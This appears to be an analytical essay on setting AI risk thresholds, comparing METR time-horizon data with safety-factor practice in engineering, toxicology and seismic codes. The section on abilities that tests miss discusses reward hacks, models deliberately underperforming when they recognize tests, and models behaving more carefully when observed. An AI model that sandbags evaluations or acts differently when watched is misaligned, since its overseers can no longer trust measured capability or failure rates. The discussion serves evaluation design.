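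The 16-hour figure is a rough lower bound. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the suite it introduced in January (METR, 2026) has only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the constant-rate estimate would double to 28 minutes, while the logistic estimate would fall to less than a minute. Better performance on long tasks would therefore make the model look more reliable on short tasks under the constant-rate assumption but less reliable under the logistic one.

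Fixing the shape of the curve can have strange effects. METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The record was now strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. A logistic curve fits occasional failures on easy tasks poorly, so a few of them can flatten the whole curve.

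Such failures may also put a ceiling on reliability. METR tried a curve capped at 99.5%, partly because research suggests that people fail at one in 100 to one in 200 trivial tasks. If an AI model has a similar ceiling, a developer could not meet a 99.9% target by limiting the model to shorter tasks, however short they were.

Even the horizontal scale is doubtful in this region. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard METR's tasks are for AI and finds that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. All three 99% estimates are roughly in that range, so 2-minute and 14-minute tasks may differ little in difficulty.

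The reason for the curve's shape also matters. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because the same curve could arise if each task had a constant failure rate and some tasks were harder than others. Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. In METR's older data, Zhao's estimates for five leading models suggest that the failure rate doesn't fall and may rise. The newer data don't settle the question, because the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

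If the failure rate rises during a task, splitting long jobs into short ones with a fresh start for each should reduce failures, but if the rate falls, splitting could increase them. If tasks only differ in difficulty, a company would do better to sort them by difficulty.

A developer that can't choose between curve shapes could average over them. If the three curves for Mythos Preview get equal weight, the longest task with an average failure rate of 1% takes a person about 4 minutes. If every plausible curve must meet the target, the limit is 2 minutes. The second rule is easier to defend when nobody can justify the weights, but someone has to decide which shapes are plausible.

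None of these horizons is a safety limit, because most failed software tasks harm nobody, and when a criminal uses the model, the harm comes from the model succeeding. A horizon measured in one field also can't be applied to another. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed in absolute length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

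### Abilities that tests miss

A model's score can be too low because the testers didn't bring out everything it can do. METR tries to prevent this by first using a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main tests, with six attempts at each task, and checks whether the model had enough computing budget.

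Scores can also be too high. METR looks for *reward hacks*, in which a model passes a task without doing it as intended, and people review the suspicious runs. A model may also have seen test tasks during training. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them were legitimate.

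When a threshold sets a ceiling on capability, the dangerous error is a score that is too low. More attempts with the same setup reduce sampling error but don't reveal an ability that the setup never brings out. The symmetric bell curve in the margin formula also describes this problem poorly, because a missed ability can only make the true capability higher than the score.

It is better to include the possibility separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed an ability worth one unit.

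| Context | Average risk multiplies by | Extra margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.2 | 0.16 units |
| Agent | 1.6 | 0.25 units |
| Research tool | 6.4 | 0.46 units |

An 84th-percentile rule could largely overlook this danger, because its probability is below 16%.

A model that recognizes tests can cause two different errors. If it deliberately performs badly, its measured capability is too low, and the developer can treat this as a missed ability. If it behaves more carefully than usual, its measured failure rate is too low. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test cases and never misbehaves in those, but behaves in real use as it does in the tests it doesn't recognize. Its real failure rate would then be ten times the measured one. To rule out a real rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to rule out a measured rate of 1 in 100,000, which requires about 300,000 trials without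 a failure instead of 30,000.

The tenfold correction depends on the estimate that the model recognizes 90% of test cases. A developer could check this estimate by mixing recorded customer requests into its tests and comparing how the model behaves on the recorded requests and on the other test cases. Similar behavior would be somewhat reassuring, though the model might also recognize the recorded requests as part of a test.

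### The guard against sudden failure

The nuclear standard's check against sudden failure applies to individual parts. Talaat and Coman describe a version for whole plants that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2024. To meet its yearly failure target, a plant must have at most a 1% chance of failing at R times the design earthquake, where R depends on the target and the site's hazard curve. To guard against sudden failure, it must also have at most a 10% chance of failing at 1.4R times the design earthquake.

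The second condition matters for designs whose strength varies little. Suppose two plants each have a 1% chance of failing at the first level.

| Spread in strength | Chance of failing at the first level | Chance of failing at 1.4 times that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 85% |

The plant with the smaller spread would look better understood, but an earthquake slightly stronger than expected would almost certainly disable it. The plant would have to be about 26% stronger to pass the guard. The guard makes no difference to designs with a spread above about 0.32.

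A similar rule for AI could cap risk at ten times P* if the system turns out to be one unit more capable than the limit allows. In the invented example, the chatbot and the agent stay under this cap, but the research tool's risk rises to 55 times P*. Its margin would have to grow from 1.65 to about 2.08 units, which would cut its risk at the limit to about a fifth of P*. The rule therefore protects against a steep risk curve, but risk is no longer exactly equal across contexts.

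Capability has no natural unit, so the developer would have to tie the step to something concrete, such as how much outsiders typically improve a new model within a year by giving it better tools and more computing power. The developer could then test the permitted model with a better scaffold, a larger compute budget and its refusals removed. If dangerous successes jumped, that would suggest the limit is close to a point where risk rises steeply, even if the model passes with its normal setup.

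The same idea applies to a minimum standard for safeguards, which developers can test by switching off one protection at a time. If two independent safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, losing either one lets through 100 times as many. Four independent safeguards that each miss 10% give the same overall protection, but losing one lets through only ten times as many. If the limit were a tenfold increase, only the second design would pass. But if one discovery, such as a stolen administrator's log-in, could disable all four safeguards, the developer would have to switch them all off at once in the test, and the second design would fail too.

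## When is a fixed safety margin the better rule?

A fixed safety margin is the better rule when a developer can't tell real differences between deployment contexts from errors in its estimates. It can also protect against some dangers that risk calculations leave out. A risk-based threshold is better when the evidence shows which contexts need more protection than others. Established industries tend to use both fixed margins and risk-based thresholds.

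### Protection without probabilities

Engineers have used numerical safety factors since about the 1860s. With a safety factor of 2, they design a bridge to carry twice the heaviest load they expect. A factor multiplies and a margin adds, but on a logarithmic scale they amount to the same thing. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five sources of failure that these factors compensate for:

- loads heavier than expected
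- materials weaker than expected
- errors in the theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human mistakes, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probabilities, although they rarely have enough data on the extremes. The other three sources are mostly errors in the analysis or in how people apply it. Hansson doubts that anyone can accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong.

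Hansson imagines a ship that, according to a risk analysis, is almost certain never to sink. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, so a cost-benefit test favors leaving them out. He thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the result could be disastrous if the analysis is wrong. Lifeboats are an extra barrier rather than a safety margin, but he defends safety margins for the same reason.

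The analyst's risk calculation might show that lifeboats are worth their cost if it included the chance that the analysis itself is wrong. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and a 1-in-100 chance that the ship sinks if it is, the overall chance of sinking is at least 1 in 100,000. But the 1-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and a rule that every ship must carry lifeboats doesn't depend on that guess.

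A safety margin protects against an unknown danger only if the danger depends on the quantity the margin limits. Keeping a security research tool well below a dangerous level of capability helps if the tests missed an ability, but not if the tool leaks its users' files, which a weaker model could do just as easily. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* says that engineers should apply a factor to every way in which a structure can fail, such as permanent bending and metal fatigue.

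Fixed rules are also easy to follow. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell give the example of staying three seconds behind the car in front, which leaves a gap of about 83 meters at 100 kilometers per hour. The rule reflects what is known about reaction times and brakes, but drivers only have to count. Clausen and Cantwell treat such rules as ways to make decisions, not as definitions of the right decision. A developer could likewise use a risk calculation to choose a margin, then ask auditors only to check that each system keeps to it.

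A fixed margin is also harder to weaken in a particular case, since a manager who wants to release a model can't get a wider limit by adjusting a few probabilities. People argue about the rule itself instead. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* describes many disputes over the values of safety factors, which can shift market share between building materials or make it impossible to approve existing structures. Having the dispute when the rule is made is still useful, because the people who set the margin don't yet know which product it will hold back.

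### The case for calculating the risk

The same safety factor can provide very different protection. If two beams are both typically twice as strong as the loads they carry, the one whose ratio of strength to load varies more can be much more likely to fail.

| Variation in the ratio (standard deviation of its logarithm) | Chance of failure with a factor of 2 | Factor needed for a 1-in-1,000 chance |
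|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 3,800 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 24 | 3.4 |

The safety factor of 2 is slightly larger than necessary for one beam and much too small for the other. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that a single safety factor therefore has little engineering meaning, and that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety.

The calculated probability of failure depends on how engineers set up the calculation. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* compares building codes based on probabilities and finds that two codes can be about equally justifiable yet imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. It therefore calls for a standard code. Without a common method, two AI developers could both report a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and mean very different things.

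In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both approaches. They find risk calculations particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but in most applications uncertainty prevents the calculations from giving an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

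This moderately supports uniform-risk thresholds. A calculation may help decide which of two contexts needs more protection even if neither of its probabilities is accurate, but it is much weaker evidence that both contexts are safe enough.

### Risk thresholds for AI companies

The same debate has taken place over AI. Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds:

- They deal directly with harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability.
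- They can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for cyber and biological risks, which helps a company divide its safety effort sensibly. Risk estimates without a threshold could do this too.
- They make it more likely that a company will act on its estimates.
- A company that decides in advance how much risk is acceptable has less room to excuse whatever level it later finds.
- Regulators can set a limit on risk without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date, although they then need the expertise to check companies' estimates.

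The main argument Koessler and colleagues give against risk thresholds is that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. AI also has so many uses that no developer could foresee or answer for all the consequences, so regulators would have to specify which harms count. Setting thresholds also requires difficult moral choices, such as how much weight to give future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

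The remaining objection is that a risk threshold gives developers a reason to estimate low. Small adjustments have a large effect because the probabilities are multiplied. If an analyst lowers each of five probabilities in a chain by 30%, the estimated risk falls by 83%. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, and having regulators check the results. A fixed margin has fewer inputs to adjust, but a developer can still choose favorable tests.

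This is why they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. For example, a company that crosses a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A company might also keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates, if it has good reason to distrust those estimates or if the capability has large benefits. That flexibility is sensible given the evidence, but it also lets companies make some of the excuses that risk thresholds are meant to prevent.

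The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has similar reservations. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society. But AI has little history and may fail in new ways, whereas aviation regulators can draw on data and well-understood failures. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise. It concedes that they may not account for how people will use a system after release. A developer needs that information to compare contexts.

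A later report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), describes two thresholds, applied in sequence, that allow more for differences in context. When a model reaches a dangerous capability, the company decides whether the model and its safeguards are acceptable for the planned deployment. Meta, for instance, considers whether it will keep the model closed, release it to a few users or publish its weights. Companies could use a common risk target in this decision, but the Forum describes current AI risk estimates as mostly qualitative.

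The Forum warns of "risk creep" when companies judge only the marginal risk of each model. Ten models that each add a yearly risk of 0.5 in 10,000 would all meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they would add about 5 in 10,000. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the Forum worries that it could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI regulation should combine fixed requirements with risk calculations. They found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors all do this. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff, however unlikely that is. A nuclear plant must withstand a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe.

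Fixed lists can leave out important combinations of failures. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved a series of equipment failures and human errors that had been hard to predict with traditional analysis. According to Touzet and colleagues, probabilistic methods were well suited to such a scenario and became much more influential after the accident. They also warn that strong fixed guarantees are difficult for AI because developers don't understand well enough how their models work internally. A margin on a test score is therefore a much weaker guarantee than the airliner's ability to climb on its remaining engines.

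### Toxicology's factor of 100

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they set limits for chemicals. In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing a dose that caused no harm in animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Hansson's *Safety Factors* explains that toxicologists now often treat the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by another factor of 10 for differences among people.

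The total can differ from 100. Clausen and Cantwell list further factors for short studies, incomplete data and expert judgment. The factor for incomplete data alone ranges from 1 to 100, so that choice alone can change the permitted dose a hundredfold. They also note that better knowledge doesn't always justify a smaller factor. For example, a new study might show that people are much more than ten times as sensitive as rats.

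Hansson's entry also explains that how much a safety factor reduces risk depends on how risk changes with dose. Suppose a chemical has a no-effect dose in animal tests of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, so the factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.1 milligrams. Suppose also that people react like the animals and that the true risk at 10 milligrams is 1%. A test on 50 animals would still show no harm at that dose 60% of the time.

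| How risk changes with dose | Risk at 0.1 milligrams | Factor needed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root of the dose | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| In proportion to the dose | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| With the square of the dose | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 |

The same safety factor of 100 leaves risks that differ a thousandfold across the three rows. This is the AI margin formula without measurement error. A factor of 100 is a margin of 4.6 units on a natural-log scale, and the steepness k is 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three rows. Toxicologists can't tell which row applies, because the relationship between dose and risk is always unknown at very low doses.

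Toxicologists can improve the starting point by using a *benchmark dose*, which is the dose at which a curve fitted to the data reaches a chosen level of harm, such as harm to 10% of animals. The no-effect dose tends to be higher in small studies because they miss harm more often. If 30 milligrams harms 5% of animals, a group of 50 will show no harm 8% of the time, and a group of 10 will show none 60% of the time. When a study misses the harm, the no-effect dose may rise from 10 to 30 milligrams, which triples the permitted intake. If toxicologists instead use the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose, a smaller study usually leads to a lower permitted intake.

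Starting from a benchmark dose still doesn't equalize risk. If that dose harms 10% of animals, dividing it by 100 leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000 when risk is proportional to the dose, but 1 in 100,000 when risk is proportional to the square of the dose.

Probabilistic methods replace each factor with a range of possible values. Suppose there are two independent factors, each with a typical value of 1 and a value of at most 10 in 95% of cases, and their logarithms follow bell curves. The two are rarely extreme at once, so a combined factor of 26 is enough in 95% of cases, and the customary 100 (10 × 10) is enough in 99%. With three such factors, 54 is enough in 95% of cases, compared with the customary 1,000.

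Separate AI margins can add up in the same way. A developer might keep one unit of margin each for test errors, future improvements and weak safeguards, with each unit covering 95% of cases. If the three errors are independent, a total of 1.7 units instead of 3 would cover the combined error in 95% of cases. But the developer may need the full 3 units if one mistake affects all three.

### Fixed caps in the earthquake codes

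American building codes make an exception for sites near active faults, where a fixed rule caps the design shaking regardless of how often large earthquakes occur. In 1997 the cap was 150% of the median shaking from a typical large earthquake on the fault, and it later became the 84th percentile of that shaking. According to the commentary on the 1997 provisions, the cap kept protection in coastal California close to the level in the 1994 provisions and avoided more drastic changes.

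Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017), in *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*, calculated how the cap affected collapse risk under the 2015 maps. Between 11 and 12 million people lived in places where the cap applied. The chance of collapse there was generally 2% to 3% in 50 years, and as much as 9.5%, compared with the target of 1%. It also varied between places with similar hazards, ranging from 1% to 7% at about twice the level of shaking where the caps begin to matter.

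One proposal was a target that rises explicitly with the hazard, from 1% to about 3%. For more than 90% of the people in capped areas, the design shaking would change by no more than 20%. For short, stiff buildings, it would fall from 2.0g to 1.7g in Los Angeles and rise from 1.5g to 1.9g in San Jose.

Stewart, Luco and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions*, report that the caps leave risk higher mainly in coastal California. Recent fault models have also made a fault's typical large earthquake difficult to define, so the fixed rule is no longer as simple to apply. Stewart and colleagues describe two ways to phase out the caps. Officials could modestly raise the permitted collapse risk nationwide, which would remove the perceived need for caps, or raise it only near California's most active faults. The 2020 federal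 recommendations adopted neither proposal, and the 2022 ASCE standard kept the caps.

The risk-based part of the code has a different weakness, its generic fragility curve. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* raises doubts about the curve for earthquakes where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, and for the strong pulses of shaking close to a fault. Engineers can calculate the extra risk from a cap, but an error in the fragility curve is harder to notice because the calculation still gives a 1% risk at every site.

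The caps are poor evidence against a fixed *minimum* margin. They limit how much protection the code requires, because engineers use whichever value is lower. An AI developer that wants to guard against mistakes should instead use whichever margin is wider.

### Choosing between the rules

The choice depends largely on whether the estimated differences between contexts are real. In the invented example, the estimated steepness was 1 for the chatbot, 2 for the company agent and 4 for the security research tool. If the true steepness is 2 in all three contexts, a common margin gives them equal risk, while margins calculated separately from the estimates make their risks unequal.

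| Rule | Largest gap in risk if the estimates are right | Largest gap if every context has a steepness of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common margin of 2.55 units | More than 300 times | None |
| Margins calculated from the estimates | None | About 470 times |
| Estimates moved halfway toward 2 | 14 times | 18 times |

For the last row, the developer moves each estimate halfway toward 2 on a logarithmic scale, giving 1.4, 2 and 2.8. This seems a good default when the evidence is mixed, because it avoids the largest gaps whichever assumption is right. With better evidence, the developer can rely more on each context's own estimate.

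A fixed safety margin, the same for every context, is more suitable for new products with few relevant tests, or when the people who calculate the risk would profit from a low estimate. It still has to be wide enough for the riskiest plausible context, which may lose a lot of value in safer ones. Separate thresholds make most sense for uses with frequent, countable failures, such as robotaxis, and where an unnecessarily wide margin would lose a lot of value.

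Structural design codes have moved from one overall safety factor to *partial safety factors*, which treat different uncertainties separately (Teichgraeber, Köhler and Straub, 2021). In the version that Clausen and Cantwell explain, an engineer starts with an unusually heavy load and an unusually low strength, then multiplies the load by one factor and divides the strength by another. If the load is 100 tons, the strength is 200 tons and the factors are 1.5 and 1.2, the engineer accepts the design because 150 tons is less than 167. This is a useful compromise because specialists can use probabilities to choose the factors, while other engineers need only simple arithmetic.

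An AI developer could also combine a calculated margin with a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 2 units, the chatbot and the agent would keep their calculated margins of 4.73 and 2.55, while the research tool's margin would rise from 1.65 to 2. The research tool's users would lose 0.35 units of capability, and its estimated yearly risk would fall from 1.0 to 0.25 in 10,000. If the tests had missed an ability worth one unit, the risk would be about 14 in 10,000 instead of 55. The developer should choose the minimum before calculating the margins, so that it can't pick a number so low that it never applies.

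## Should every context carry the same risk?

Equal risk is a reasonable default for deployments that offer similar services and would do similar harm if they failed. Differences in the severity of harm, consent or the cost of protection are good reasons to let the risk differ too. Either way, somebody has to choose which measure of risk to use. Limiting the risk from each deployment also doesn't limit the total risk from all of them.

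### What should be equal?

Suppose two firms use the same AI agent to pay wages and expenses, and each failure leaves one employee unpaid. The small firm has 10 employees and makes 1,000 payments a year, and each failure costs $10,000. The large firm has 5,000 employees and makes 100,000 payments a year, and each failure costs $1,000. If every payment has the same 1-in-10-million chance of failing, the firms differ on every other measure of risk.

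| Measure | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per payment | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of failure per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly chance for each employee | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $1 | $10 |

The large firm can expect 100 times as many failures as the small firm and ten times the loss, yet each of its employees faces a fifth of the risk. To match the small firm's yearly failure rate, it would have to make each payment 100 times less likely to fail. Its employees would then face 1/500 of the risk that the small firm's employees do.

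Koessler and colleagues note that aviation limits risk per flight-hour, while the nuclear industry limits it per reactor-year. An hourly limit suits passengers because they choose how much to fly. People who live beside a reactor face its risk all year, however little electricity they use, so a yearly limit suits them better. By the same reasoning, a limit per use suits harm to the person using an AI system, and a yearly limit suits harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

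How the harm is spread among people also matters. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) discusses the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr described a way of valuing harm in which one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. Many regulators now set separate limits on *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person dies, and *societal risk*, the chance that one event kills many people. In the American nuclear industry, the individual limit applies to people within 1 mile of a plant and the societal limit to those within 50 miles.

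Earthquake engineers found that equalizing the risk of collapse did not equalize economic losses. Cook, Liel and colleagues (2019), in *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses*, estimated losses for modern concrete, steel, wood and precast buildings designed to different sets of values. Even under the risk-targeted maps, which specify the same collapse risk everywhere, losses varied with building type and site. One likely reason is that an earthquake can do expensive damage to a building without bringing it close to collapse. At sites near active faults where fixed caps limit the design values, those values were up to 30% lower than the risk-targeted ones, and expected losses were up to 40% higher.

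Engineers could instead make economic loss the design objective, a newer approach that *Hazard Risk and Loss based Design* (2023) describes. This would probably make collapse risk unequal again, so the choice depends on whether the public cares more about deaths or repair costs.

### Arguments for and against equality

The main argument for equal risk is fairness. If two towns get the same service from the same AI agent, it is hard to justify exposing one town's residents to ten times the risk. Without a common target, a developer might also set the loosest limits where people are least able to complain. A single public standard is also easier to check, because outsiders can compare every deployment with one number instead of judging a separate justification for each.

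The arguments against equal risk are that contexts differ in their benefits, in whether people consent to the risk, and in how severe the harm could be. A medical tool that saves many lives may justify more risk than a tool for writing advertisements. Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify a looser threshold, but think it would be extremely hard to weigh scientific advances against harms such as discrimination.

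Consent can justify a higher risk only for the people who give it. Security researchers can agree to use an AI tool that might damage their own computers, but they can't accept the risk for a hospital that criminals might attack with a stolen copy of the tool. Most severe risks from AI fall partly on outsiders, so consent seems a weak reason for a looser target in those cases.

Some people also need more protection than others. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI developer could similarly set a stricter target for a chatbot that children use.

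The strongest reason to allow different probabilities of harm in different contexts is that the harms differ in severity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm and specifying in advance which protections each tier needs. Measured by expected harm, a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10 deaths is as bad as a 1-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths.

Koessler and colleagues point out that the Dutch nuclear industry is stricter about large accidents. Its limit on the yearly probability of an accident is 1 in 100,000 if it kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million if it kills 100, and 1 in a billion if it kills 1,000. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, although a tenfold fall would be enough to keep expected deaths equal. Whether a society should be this averse to large accidents is a moral question that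 we can't settle by estimating risk.

### Stricter targets for hospitals

American building codes aim for equal risk but also account for how severe a collapse would be. The target of a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years applies to ordinary buildings. Engineering Express' *ASCE 7 Risk Category Summary* places homes and most businesses in Risk Category II, schools and gathering places in III, and hospitals and emergency utilities in IV. Each category has its own accepted chance of collapse in the "maximum considered earthquake", the mapped shaking at the site. The table's figures come from STRUCTURE magazine's *Thoughts on Building Seismic Performance Objectives* for the 2010 standard and from ideCAD, a maker of engineering software, for the 2016 standard.

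| Category | 2010 standard | 2016 standard |
|---|---|---|
| II, such as homes | 10% | 10% |
| III, such as schools | 6% | 5% |
| IV, such as hospitals | 3% | 2.5% |

If building strength has a spread of 0.6, the value used in the maps, a typical hospital must be about 1.5 times as strong as a typical ordinary building to cut its chance of collapse from 10% to 2.5%. On typical hazard curves, that extra strength lowers its collapse risk over 50 years from 1% to about 0.25%.

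Engineers apply the stricter requirement through an *importance factor*, a multiplier that depends on the category. STRUCTURE magazine's *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes* explains that the 2022 standard dropped these factors for snow and ice because the maps for those loads are now based on rarer events for more important buildings. The standard kept the factors for earthquakes.

Seismic standards protect hospitals more than ordinary buildings, partly because people elsewhere will need them after an earthquake. The objectives in FEMA's *NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions for New Buildings and Other Structures* include avoiding "loss of function in critical facilities" as well as preventing deaths and injuries. Similarly, if an AI agent that dispatches ambulances and one that books haircuts have the same failure rate, the expected harm from the ambulance agent is far greater.

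The codes still aim for equal risk within each category, so a hospital in Memphis has the same target as one in Sacramento. This seems like a good model for AI, with one target for each level of severity.

### The cheapest way to divide the risk

An economist might object that equal risk wastes money, even when every failure does the same harm. If the total risk is fixed, the cheapest way to divide it is to make the cost of removing one more unit of risk the same in every context.

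Suppose reducing a context's yearly risk to R costs −a ln R, where a measures how expensive safety is in that context. Halving the risk then costs 0.69a, whatever the starting point. A developer deploys in two contexts, with a = 1 in the first and a = 3 in the second, and wants their yearly risks to add up to 2 in 10,000.

The cost of removing one more small unit of risk is a/R, the slope of the cost curve. If both contexts have a risk of 1 in 10,000, that unit costs three times as much to remove in the second context as in the first. The developer can therefore save money by making the first context safer and the second riskier until 1/R₁ = 3/R₂. With total risk held at 2 in 10,000, this happens when the risk is 0.5 in 10,000 in the first context and 1.5 in 10,000 in the second.

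| Risk in the first context | Risk in the second context | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 36.84 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 36.52 |
| 0.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 36.32 |

The cheapest way to divide the risk among contexts costs only 1.4% less than equal risk. If the developer spent the savings on more safety, the total risk would fall from 2 to 1.75 in 10,000, or 12% fewer failures.

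One objection is that this is unfair to people in the second context, who would bear three times the risk of people in the first only because they are more expensive to protect. They might be patients of a small clinic that can't afford security staff. A lower total risk doesn't compensate them, because even if the developer spent all the savings on safety, their own risk would be 1.32 in 10,000, about a third higher than if both contexts carried equal risk.

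Fairness seems the better guide here, because the gain is small and one group faces more risk as a result. The economist's case is stronger when costs differ more. If a were 30 in the second context instead of 3, the developer could prevent 42% of failures at no extra cost, and the second group's risk would be only 12% higher than under equality.

A compromise is to let risks differ between contexts but cap the highest one. With a cap of 1.2 in 10,000, the developer in the original example keeps about 60% of the possible saving, because the first small departures from equal risk save the most.

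Engineers have made a similar economic complaint about the building codes. STRUCTURE magazine (2021) objects that buildings in areas with few earthquakes must be designed for rarer events than buildings in areas with many, and that the risk-targeted maps didn't correct this. The difference isn't unfair in itself, since the rarity of the design earthquake is only a means of limiting collapse. But it raises the question of whether the same money would prevent more deaths or damage elsewhere.

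### Where the target comes from

Requiring equal risk across contexts doesn't determine how high that risk should be. A 1-in-10 yearly chance of disaster in every context would meet the requirement, but nobody would accept it.

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators choose a limit. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. A few weigh costs against benefits. Most appear to copy another industry or country, which may be why so many use a limit of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death.

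Industries and countries agree much less about large accidents. The yearly chance they accept of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. An AI developer that borrowed a target could therefore cite a precedent for very different levels of risk.

Comparing risk limits also requires converting them to the same units. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours amounts to about 3 in a million per year. That lies between the British nuclear limits for unacceptable risk (1 in 10,000 per year) and broadly acceptable risk (1 in a million per year), although the per-hour figure looks far stricter than both.

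A common rule for risks between two such limits is that they must be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 a year and prevents $40,000 of expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it, because the cost is only a quarter more than the benefit.

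ALARP allows risk to differ between contexts. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that Britain's nuclear regulator judges each plant individually, so risk reduction can differ between plants. Two plants could both comply with risks almost a hundredfold apart if safety is much cheaper to improve at one of them. The principle thus resembles the capped compromise, in which nobody bears more risk than the upper limit and cost matters below it. American regulators rely more on fixed numbers. A reactor's yearly chance of core damage must be below 1 in 10,000, and its yearly chance of a large radioactive release must be below 1 in a million.

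Cost-benefit analysis would be hard to do well for AI. Maritime regulators used aviation companies' revenues to estimate how much benefit justifies one expected death. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not reflect many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis does not suit dangers that are highly uncertain or harms that are hard to quantify.

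Proposals for AI have so far concentrated on which outcomes are intolerable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risks. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) want these thresholds to cover discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They recommend estimating both likelihood and severity and leaving a safety margin, and they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data. But they offer a template rather than explicit red lines, so their work doesn't supply a P*.

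People also disagree about who should choose the level of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have gone beyond that role and set the tolerable level themselves, citing an arms race with China. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. This argument is strong where outsiders bear the harm. A developer can report the drawbacks of a stricter target, but it shouldn't alone decide how much danger other people must accept.

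### Marginal risk and moving baselines

A target can limit either the total risk in a context or only the marginal risk that a model adds to some baseline. Marginal risk is often more useful for a decision about one model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an openly released model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with these existing alternatives.

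The increase has to be measured as an absolute amount. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The first would mean far more additional deaths.

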